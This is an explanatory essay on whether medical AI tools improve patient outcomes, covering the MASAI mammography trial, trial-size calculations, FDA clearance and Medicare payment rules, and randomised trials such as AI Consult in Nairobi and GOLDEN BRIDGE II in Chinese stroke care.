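In breast screening, the obvious measure of success is how many cancers the readers find. A higher count could mean that they find dangerous cancers sooner. It could also mean overdiagnosis, in which they find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, and some women have surgery they did not need. (Counting polyps in colonoscopy raises the same doubt.)

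Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, help show whether the extra cancers found at screening are dangerous or harmless. Finding dangerous ones should reduce the number of interval cancers, while finding harmless ones will leave it about the same.

A change in screening can find more cancers without reducing interval cancers, as happened when New South Wales switched from film to digital mammography, which did not involve AI. Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2025) studied 2.7 million screens in *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. Radiologists detected 4.86 cancers per 1,000 screens with film and 6.11 with digital images, but interval cancers rose from 2.56 to 2.84 per 1,000.

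These comparisons span different years, and breast cancer may have become more common. When the researchers adjusted for trends over time, detection rose by only 0.07 per 1,000 at the switch. Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread, and slightly fewer invasive cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial measured interval cancers with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

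| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to 18% more interval cancers, so the AI narrowly met the standard.

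The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is nevertheless subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases" and reports 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These differences favour AI, but the researchers present them as descriptive results, not as statistical tests.

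A result that is no worse is still useful here, because radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. A screening service that is short of radiologists could find that saving worthwhile even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Screening sensitivity counts interval cancers as the missed cases, so every extra cancer found at screening increases it, even one that would never have harmed anybody. With the same rate of interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. The extra detections alone therefore account for about two thirds of the apparent gain.

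Those detections amounted to 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean that only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. The rest may be cancers that the next mammogram would have caught, so the women were diagnosed sooner, or cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favors the more hopeful explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Ductal carcinoma in situ therefore did not make up a large share of them, but a small invasive cancer can also grow very slowly. The next round of screening should help to settle the question, because if AI only found cancers earlier, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

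Interval cancers are closer to what patients care about than detection rates because each one is a known cancer that screening failed to catch, often found after the woman noticed a symptom herself. These cancers are also more dangerous on average. *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women’s Health Initiative Trials* cites studies in which women with interval cancers had two to three times the risk of dying from breast cancer compared with women whose cancers were found by screening. Part of that gap is misleading, since screening tends to find slow-growing cancers and survival is measured from an earlier date when screening finds the cancer. Other studies found that women with interval cancers died at about the same rate as women with breast cancer who had not been screened.

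*Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* reports that a low rate of interval cancers was one of the predictors of a later fall in breast cancer deaths in the randomised trials of screening. This trial-level evidence makes interval cancers a plausible surrogate for deaths. However, those trials compared screening with no screening, while MASAI compared two ways of reading mammograms, and treatment has improved since the earlier trials. No one has shown how large a reduction in interval cancers would be enough to predict fewer deaths from a change in how mammograms are read.

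MASAI followed the women for two years, which is too short to compare deaths. The 11 fewer interval cancers with AI would also mean few deaths prevented, about two among some 53,000 women if one in five of those cancers proved fatal. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the researchers had tested one AI system in one country and had not evaluated long-term outcomes. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that studies of later screening rounds with the same women would help establish the long-term benefits and risks.

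## Why patient outcomes are seldom measured

The MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women and was still far too small to compare deaths. Most trials of decision tools would also be too small, because the effect of a gain in accuracy shrinks at each step of the test-treatment pathway. The way governments clear and pay for devices also gives companies little reason to attempt a trial that measures patient outcomes.

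### From a more sensitive test to deaths avoided

As an invented example, suppose doctors test 10,000 people for a serious illness that 2% of them have, and a new version of the software raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%. Doctors act on 70% of the extra cases it detects, and 80% of those patients take the treatment as prescribed. The treatment saves 2.5 lives for every 100 people who take it.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
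|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 10,000 × 2% | 200 |
| Extra cases found | 200 × (90% − 80%) | 20 |
| Extra cases that doctors act on | 20 × 70% | 14 |
| Extra patients treated as prescribed | 14 × 80% | 11.2 |
| Deaths avoided | 11.2 × 2.5% | 0.28 |

The new version prevents about one death for every 36,000 people tested, and this may be an overestimate. The cases that only the new version finds are often milder, and people with mild illness usually gain less from treatment. If treatment saved one life for every 100 of these patients, the number of deaths prevented would fall to 0.11.

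Developers can also make software more sensitive by lowering the threshold for an alert, but this produces more false alarms. Among 9,800 healthy people, each percentage point of lost specificity adds 98 false alarms. If one in 350 of the people with a false alarm died from a follow-up procedure, those deaths would cancel the whole gain. Most follow-up tests are far safer than that, but major surgery often isn't.

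### How many people a trial would need

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives n, the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who have the event without the new tool, and p₂ is the share who have it with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two arms. The estimate of 19,000 patients for a trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index came from this formula, with p₁ = 7% and p₂ = 6%.

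Suppose 0.2% of the people tested die during the trial, or 20 in every 10,000. The new software lowers that to 19.72, so p₁ is 0.002 and p₂ is 0.001972:

n = 7.84 × 0.003964 ÷ 0.000028² ≈ 40 million

The trial would need 80 million people across its two arms. About 79,000 people would die in each arm, with some 1,100 fewer deaths in the arm with the new software. The trial would have to be this big because chance alone would often put the arms a few hundred deaths apart.

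The answer depends heavily on what the trial compares and which outcome it counts.

| Invented trial | Event rate without the tool | Event rate with it | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, counting deaths | 0.2% | 0.1972% | 40 million |
| The same, where illness and deaths are ten times as common | 2% | 1.972% | 3.9 million |
| Software with 90% sensitivity against no testing | 0.2% | 0.1748% | 460,000 |
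| Software that chooses a brace, counting people who fall | 40% | 32% | 560 |
| The same, but few therapists follow its advice | 40% | 37% | 4,100 |

Some designs reduce these numbers, for example by randomising only people whose results differ between the two versions. But the trials in the last two rows don't need a special design. Where the outcome is common and the tool could plausibly change it by several percentage points, an ordinary trial is feasible, and the 40 million figure doesn't justify skipping one.

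The trials that companies do register are mostly small. Of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to AI devices, nine had fewer than 100 participants and another 16 had between 100 and 500. A trial of 500 people, with 250 in each arm, has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an event rate from 10% to a little under 4%, and few decision tools could have an effect that large.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

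A company normally has to run large trials before it can sell a new drug in the US. Most AI devices reach the market through a different route, called 510(k) after a section of US law, in which the company shows the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing. The route is for moderate-risk devices, which include most AI tools. High-risk devices need clinical evidence before approval.

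Under this rule, a company can get a device cleared without showing that either its own product or the earlier one helps patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence therefore pass from one generation of devices to the next. DePuy's ASR hip, which involved no AI, came to market the same way.

Performance testing often means running the software on stored scans. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices it covered had this kind of retrospective test and 8.6% had a formal prospective trial. For the other 22.8%, manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to an earlier one. Seven devices went through a quicker review meant for changes to a company's existing product, and four of them had no clinical testing.

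Equivalence is a reasonable standard for many of these changes. Repeating a trial because a company has redesigned the menu of a scan viewer would waste money and patients' time. But the chain of equivalent devices may start with one that nobody has shown to be useful.

### Payment for use

Once the FDA has cleared a device, hospitals and insurers generally pay for it whether or not patients get better. Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, usually uses fee-for-service, which pays for a defined set of activities, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMS to Test 'Outcome-Aligned Payments' for Tech-Supported Care*. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, and that investors value AI start-ups largely on milestones such as clearance.

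A company that runs an outcome trial has a lot to lose, and it can keep selling its product without one, whether or not the product helps patients. If the trial finds a benefit, rivals with equivalent products can cite it without having paid for it. If it finds none, the company has spent years and a great deal of money on evidence against its own product.

### Changing software and scattered records

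MASAI began randomising women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers appeared in 2026. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that software changes so quickly that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues used language models that were several generations old by the time the results were published.

US law has made updates easier, so a tool could now change several times during one trial. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will check them. The company can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

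A trial of an old version is still useful if it finds a benefit. A newer version that flags the same patients and a few more will probably help too, as long as doctors respond to it in the same way. A trial that finds no benefit is harder to apply to a newer version, because the company can argue that the newer one is better.

Outcomes are also hard to measure because the records are scattered. After a general practitioner uses the AI stethoscope, a hospital's system would record any admission and a national register would record a death, but a fall at home may go unrecorded unless somebody asks. The TRICORDER team could link records for only about half of the patients examined with the device, even though the UK has a national health service. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that a trial at many hospitals has to connect different record systems, that few hospitals share definitions of outcomes,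 and that the staff at each site need training.

### Who pays for trials and which results appear

Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials, a university sponsored one, and a partnership sponsored the other. The sponsor usually chooses the primary endpoint. Accuracy is quicker and cheaper to measure than survival, and it is more likely to give a positive result.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that companies seldom publish negative or inconclusive findings. Only 12 of the trials they counted had posted results, which is consistent with this, although some of the others may still have been running. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older people, and three reported them by race or ethnicity. So even when a company publishes all its findings, doctors may not know whether they apply to their own patients.

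### What the US regulator asks for after release

The FDA acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked how hospitals and companies measure performance after installation. The consultation closed on 1 December 2025, and the document states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules.

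The questions cover metrics, data sources and how staff use the tools. One aim was to learn how to detect and manage drift, a change in a tool's performance as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. Clinical outcomes get only a brief mention. Monitoring for drift is worthwhile, but a tool can stay equally accurate for years without benefiting patients.

Hospitals and manufacturers disagree about who should do the monitoring. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, hospitals told the FDA that manufacturers should do it and that many hospitals lack the resources. Manufacturers replied that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the complaint handling and feedback that quality rules already require.

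In *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association asks for closer monitoring of riskier devices and objects that the FDA's incident form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Adding a category for drift would help, but neither complaints nor incident reports can record a missing benefit. If a program recommends a brace no better than the one a therapist would have chosen, there is no incident to report.

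The FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, under section 522 of the main US law on medical devices. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, notes that the agency has called this authority limited and said it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Congress has asked the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release.

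The newest step is a small one, an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. The head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, said in November 2026 that ECRI had the contract. He gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

The FDA is also considering separate rules for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 covers testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes one option in the paper, an approach modelled on how medicine trains and licenses clinicians. A company would first test the finished product on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical use. That confirmation could include patient outcomes but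 need not, since licensing exams don't measure whether a doctor's patients recover.

There is also some pressure to loosen regulation. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent changes to its guidance on decision support software as somewhat deregulatory, and reports that the agency had considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

### ACCESS and TEMPO

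The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is trying to change what it pays for. When it introduced the ACCESS model, CMS (2025) wrote that "payment has not kept pace with technology-enabled care". ACCESS is a voluntary ten-year scheme in which organisations use technology to help people manage chronic conditions. It began on 5 July 2026 with more than 150 organisations, according to TechTarget. Medicare patients were receiving letters about it in November, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the scheme will expand to cover chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorder and help with quitting smoking.

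Organisations get recurring payments for each patient, but they get the full amount only if enough patients improve. For the first period, at least half must meet all their targets, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*. One such target is lowering a patient's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury.

Blood pressure is a surrogate, although the evidence for it is far stronger in long-term treatment than during an operation. The tracks for chronic pain and for depression and anxiety use patients' own reports of their symptoms, which are patient outcomes in the sense used here. With both kinds of measure, improvement from a patient's own starting point can mislead. If someone whose blood pressure averages 145 joins on a day when it is 155, an average reading a few months later will show a fall of 10 even if the technology did nothing. Patients also tend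 to join such schemes when they feel worst.

CMS describes ACCESS as a test of whether the payment method reduces spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. It was not designed to determine whether a particular tool works. But unlike fee-for-service, it gives a company a financial reason to care what happens after the software produces its output.

A companion FDA pilot, TEMPO, lets companies supply devices for ACCESS patients without first getting the usual authorisation if they collect and report data on how the devices perform. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. On 22 July 2026 it named the first, Dexcom, whose program uses glucose readings and AI to guide people with or at risk of diabetes. By September the pilot also included Limbic, which provides talking therapy through an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

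Under TEMPO, the FDA therefore asks for less evidence before release and more afterwards. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective. The pilot's value will depend on whether companies also collect data on similar patients who don't use the device. Without that comparison, the reports can't show whether patients would have improved anyway, as with the patient whose blood pressure was high on the first day.

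### Europe and the UK

The European Union now assesses some devices jointly so that each country doesn't have to repeat the work. National experts compare a device's clinical evidence with that for existing treatments. The scheme covers only selected devices in the higher risk classes (IIb and III), plus the highest-risk laboratory tests, according to the law firm Heuking (2025).

EU officials planned about five device assessments for 2026, according to the consultancy MTRC. The first two devices selected are heart implants, according to MedTech Europe's *EU Joint Clinical Assessment for medical technologies* (2026). Under the implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the assessment starts once a device has its certificate. A weak result therefore can't keep a device off the market, though it may affect whether national health systems pay for it.

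In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which it extended to AI in 2022. Under the framework, tools that diagnose or guide treatment need more evidence than tools that only help to run a service. The framework is guidance for companies and buyers, and meeting it is not a legal condition of sale.

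### Should every tool have an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want medical AI to meet staged requirements like those for drugs. Before clearance, a company would test its tool on stored data from varied patients. Around the time of clearance, it would follow at least 500 people in ordinary practice and measure safety and usability. After clearance, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people and a patient-centred endpoint, and insurers would tie payment to evidence of benefit.

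The best argument for a universal rule is that nobody can reliably predict which tools will fail. The robotic arm placed knee implants more precisely without improving patients' scores. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide corrected irregular heartbeats, but more patients died. If companies choose which of their products to test in trials, they will tend to choose those they expect to succeed.

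Supporters of outcome trials also cite two findings that are better arguments for improving accuracy studies. First, a sepsis warning system widely used in US hospitals missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Researchers found this by checking its predictions against hospital records, without an outcome trial. Second, a study covered by Healthcare Dive found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some several times, and that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. But the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, which a prospective accuracy study could detect at much lower cost than an outcome trial.

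The proposed size is also a problem. With 2,000 people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an event rate from 10% to about 6.5%, or from 2% to about 0.6%. Most tools that help patients would have smaller effects, so their trials would be inconclusive, and some readers would take that as proof that the tools are useless. Testing each of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list this way would also require more than three million participants.

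A better argument than cost for exempting many tools from outcome trials is that a diagnostic tool acts through a treatment that researchers may already have tested, while a drug acts on the body directly. If trials have shown that a stroke treatment works, and a program finds the same strokes on the same scans as a radiologist, it may be enough to show that the program does so reliably and quickly. This holds only if the patients it finds resemble those in the treatment trials and doctors act on the result as they did before. The PET scan in lung cancer failed because surgeons operated anyway, and it is still unclear how many of the extra cancers that AI found in MASAI were dangerous.

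Other tools are not meant to improve health. A program that outlines organs on a scan saves a technician time, and evaluators need to show that it does so without causing harm. Even showing a lack of harm can take a large trial when harm is rare. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%.

Requirements can also lead to deaths if they delay a useful tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. In the example at the start of this section, a service that tests a million people a year would miss the chance to prevent 28 deaths for each year it waited. If the tool didn't work as assumed, waiting would do no harm and might spare people unnecessary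 procedures. Abulibdeh and colleagues partly meet the objection by placing the outcome trial after clearance. By then, though, doctors may be unwilling to withhold the tool from a control group, and the company is already selling it, so the rule would depend on insurers being prepared to stop paying for it.

Hospitals and manufacturers both want evidence requirements to be proportionate to risk. Risk class is a poor guide to how much evidence a device needs, because it reflects how much harm the device could do if it failed and not how uncertain its benefit is. A better guide is how much of the pathway to patient benefit earlier studies have tested. A program that reads stroke scans can rely on trials of stroke treatment. Software that chooses a brace has no reference standard to match and no trial showing which stiffness prevents falls. Because it carries little risk, a rule based on risk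 class would require almost no evidence for it. Yet a group of stroke units could run a trial the size of the earlier example, with 560 people per arm.

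## What randomised trials with patient outcomes have found

In April 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that his team had reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI and that none had deaths as its primary endpoint. A few trials have since counted deaths, new strokes or failed treatments.

### Reviews of AI trials

Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 randomised trials of AI in heart and circulatory disease, with about 1.69 million patients. One trial, TRICORDER, had 1.55 million of them, and the median trial had 455. In 22 trials (71%), AI significantly improved the primary endpoint.

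Most of those endpoints were process measures or surrogates. All six trials that measured how long a task took found that AI made it faster. In one, AI cut 14 minutes from the time between a heart-attack patient's arrival at hospital and the procedure to reopen the artery. Only three trials had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint: deaths, new vascular events, or the return of an irregular heart rhythm after treatment. All three reported a benefit. The return of an irregular rhythm is closer to a surrogate, since it can happen without the patient noticing. The three exclude a trial of automated phone calls to people with atrial fibrillation, which found no clear difference in quality of life but had only 84 patients.

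Ong and colleagues judged seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias, 15 to raise some concerns and nine to be at high risk. A common reason for concern was that staff and patients knew who had the AI, which can affect care and how staff record results. About two thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year.

The most encouraging pooled result is for software that analyses scans to guide treatment. Patients whose doctors had it were less likely to have a major cardiovascular event (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96). The result pools three trials, but it is little more than the result of one, the Chinese stroke trial GOLDEN BRIDGE II, which contributed 93% of the 23,218 patients. This is a bigger weakness than the loss of statistical significance when any one trial is removed, because the reviewers' method produces very wide intervals when only two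 trials remain.

The other pooled results are for surrogates and process measures. Phone apps for people with high blood pressure lowered systolic pressure (the upper reading) by 3.2 millimetres of mercury in three trials with 621 people. AI readings of heart signals did not clearly increase the detection of heart failure. The reviewers rated the certainty of all the pooled evidence low or very low.

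The pattern is similar in intensive care. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other decision software. Eight of the ten improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was deteriorating. Two trials, one of a model that predicts sepsis and one of an early-warning system, reported fewer deaths.

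Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, covered all specialties and classed 40 of 54 trials as positive.

| Review | Trials | Favourable results | Evidence on patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues, heart and circulation | 31 | 22 improved their primary endpoint | 3 had a hard clinical primary endpoint |
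| Munoz and colleagues, intensive care | 10 | 8 improved a process measure | 2 reported fewer deaths |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues, all specialties | 54 | 40 positive, judged mainly on the primary endpoint | Not counted separately from accuracy and adherence |

A positive share of 70% to 75% is weak evidence that patients' health improved. Ceccarelli and colleagues count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, and in 12 of their trials the comparison group had no treatment or was on a waiting list, which makes a benefit easier to show. The most consistent benefits came from conversational programs, many of which coach patients directly and so are not decision tools. Results for the 15 trials of prediction and decision support were mixed.

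### AI Consult: fewer errors in 39,849 visits

Researchers have evaluated AI Consult twice at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, once measuring mainly clinicians' errors and once measuring patient outcomes. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to a language model whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark means there is optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

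Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support tool. Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care.

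The researchers also report that using the tool avoided one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% and 48%.

Those rates are very high, and the physicians judged the written record. A clinician who asks about a symptom but forgets to write it down can look as though they never asked. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill such gaps, so it could improve the ratings without changing the care patients received. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers worked for Penda and for OpenAI, which makes the language model.

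### AI Consult: the randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran the second evaluation as a cluster randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the study.

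The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

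| Result | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

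The tool clearly improved ratings of the notes in a sample of 2,000 visits, as in the earlier study. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, though, so some of the improvement may come from the model's own text.

Clinicians' behaviour changed much less. Among patients with a fever, correct use of antibiotics was similar in both groups (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55). Clinicians with AI Consult diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it. They started treatment in 23 of the 132 patients they diagnosed, compared with 36 of 153 in the other group. Both differences favoured the group without the tool, but neither was significant.

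The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought clinicians had a good reason for their choice in only 28.4% of cases.

The language model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and it excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

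### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts show slightly more treatment failures with AI Consult, but the main analysis estimated 23% lower odds of failure (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, so its readers would not learn that the adjusted estimate favours AI Consult.

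The likely cause is how patients were spread across the clinics. With only six or seven clinicians per clinic on average, chance left the groups very uneven within clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, perhaps because the patients are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

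An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 in 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 in 250 (1.2%) | 16 in 1,000 (1.6%) |
| **Both clinics** | **33 in 1,250 (2.6%)** | **26 in 1,250 (2.1%)** |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most patients in the tool group attended clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis allows each clinic and clinician to have a different underlying failure rate, so it relies mainly on comparisons within clinics.

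The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, which supports this explanation. But these estimates are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of the others.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is less certain than a result that barely changes with adjustment, because it depends on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures at 16 clinics. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. Those 90 patients are a small share of everyone enrolled, but their number is large relative to the 196 failures.

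The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. At a failure rate of 2%, that means between nine fewer and two more failures per 1,000 patients. A separate calculation in the paper gives 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The data make an effect that large unlikely, but do not rule out a smaller one that a health service might well want.

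The earlier study suggests how small the effect might be. If every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevents 13% of them, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 128,000 after allowing for the similarity of patients who see the same clinician. The actual trial had fewer than a tenth as many. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial would need about 27,000 patients, or about 40,000 after the same allowance.

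AI Consult used GPT-4o in both evaluations, a model that is now several generations old. Penda chose it for its speed, because clinicians need advice before they tell the patient what happens next. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time. A newer model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, which a review of red alerts alone can't identify. But most red alerts were already sound, so better advice would help only if clinicians acted on more of it.

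### GOLDEN BRIDGE II

The strongest evidence that an AI decision tool can improve a patient outcome comes from stroke care in China. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a cluster randomised trial of 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals. All had reached hospital within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain.

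The software at 38 of the hospitals found and measured the damaged areas on brain scans, classified the probable cause of the stroke and recommended treatment from guidelines. The cause determines how doctors try to prevent another stroke. For example, a patient whose clot formed in the heart because of an irregular rhythm usually needs an anticoagulant, while a patient with a narrowed artery usually needs drugs such as aspirin. The other 39 hospitals gave their usual care.

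| | With the software (11,054 patients) | Usual care (10,549 patients) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 (2.9%) | 416 (3.9%) | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 (4.0%) | 576 (5.5%) | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |

A new vascular event meant another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease. At three months, hospitals with the software had one fewer event for about every 95 patients treated. Bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, did not differ significantly between the groups.

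Disability and deaths from any cause also did not differ significantly at three, six or 12 months. The researchers counted patients as disabled if they scored 3 to 6 on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). One of the physicians who rated the paper for the American College of Physicians thought it slightly odd that disability did not improve when other outcomes did.

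The two results are compatible because most disability after a stroke comes from the first stroke, and the software mainly helps to prevent the next one. If 15% of patients are disabled at three months under usual care, and half of the prevented events would have left someone disabled, the software would reduce disability from 15% to about 14.5%. A trial would need about 79,000 patients in each arm to detect that difference reliably, so this trial could not have settled whether the software reduces disability.

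The *BMJ* paper found no significant difference in deaths at six months. NeuroNews' earlier article, *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025), covered a conference presentation in which deaths within six months were 2.0% with the software and 2.3% without it (hazard ratio 0.78, p = 0.007).

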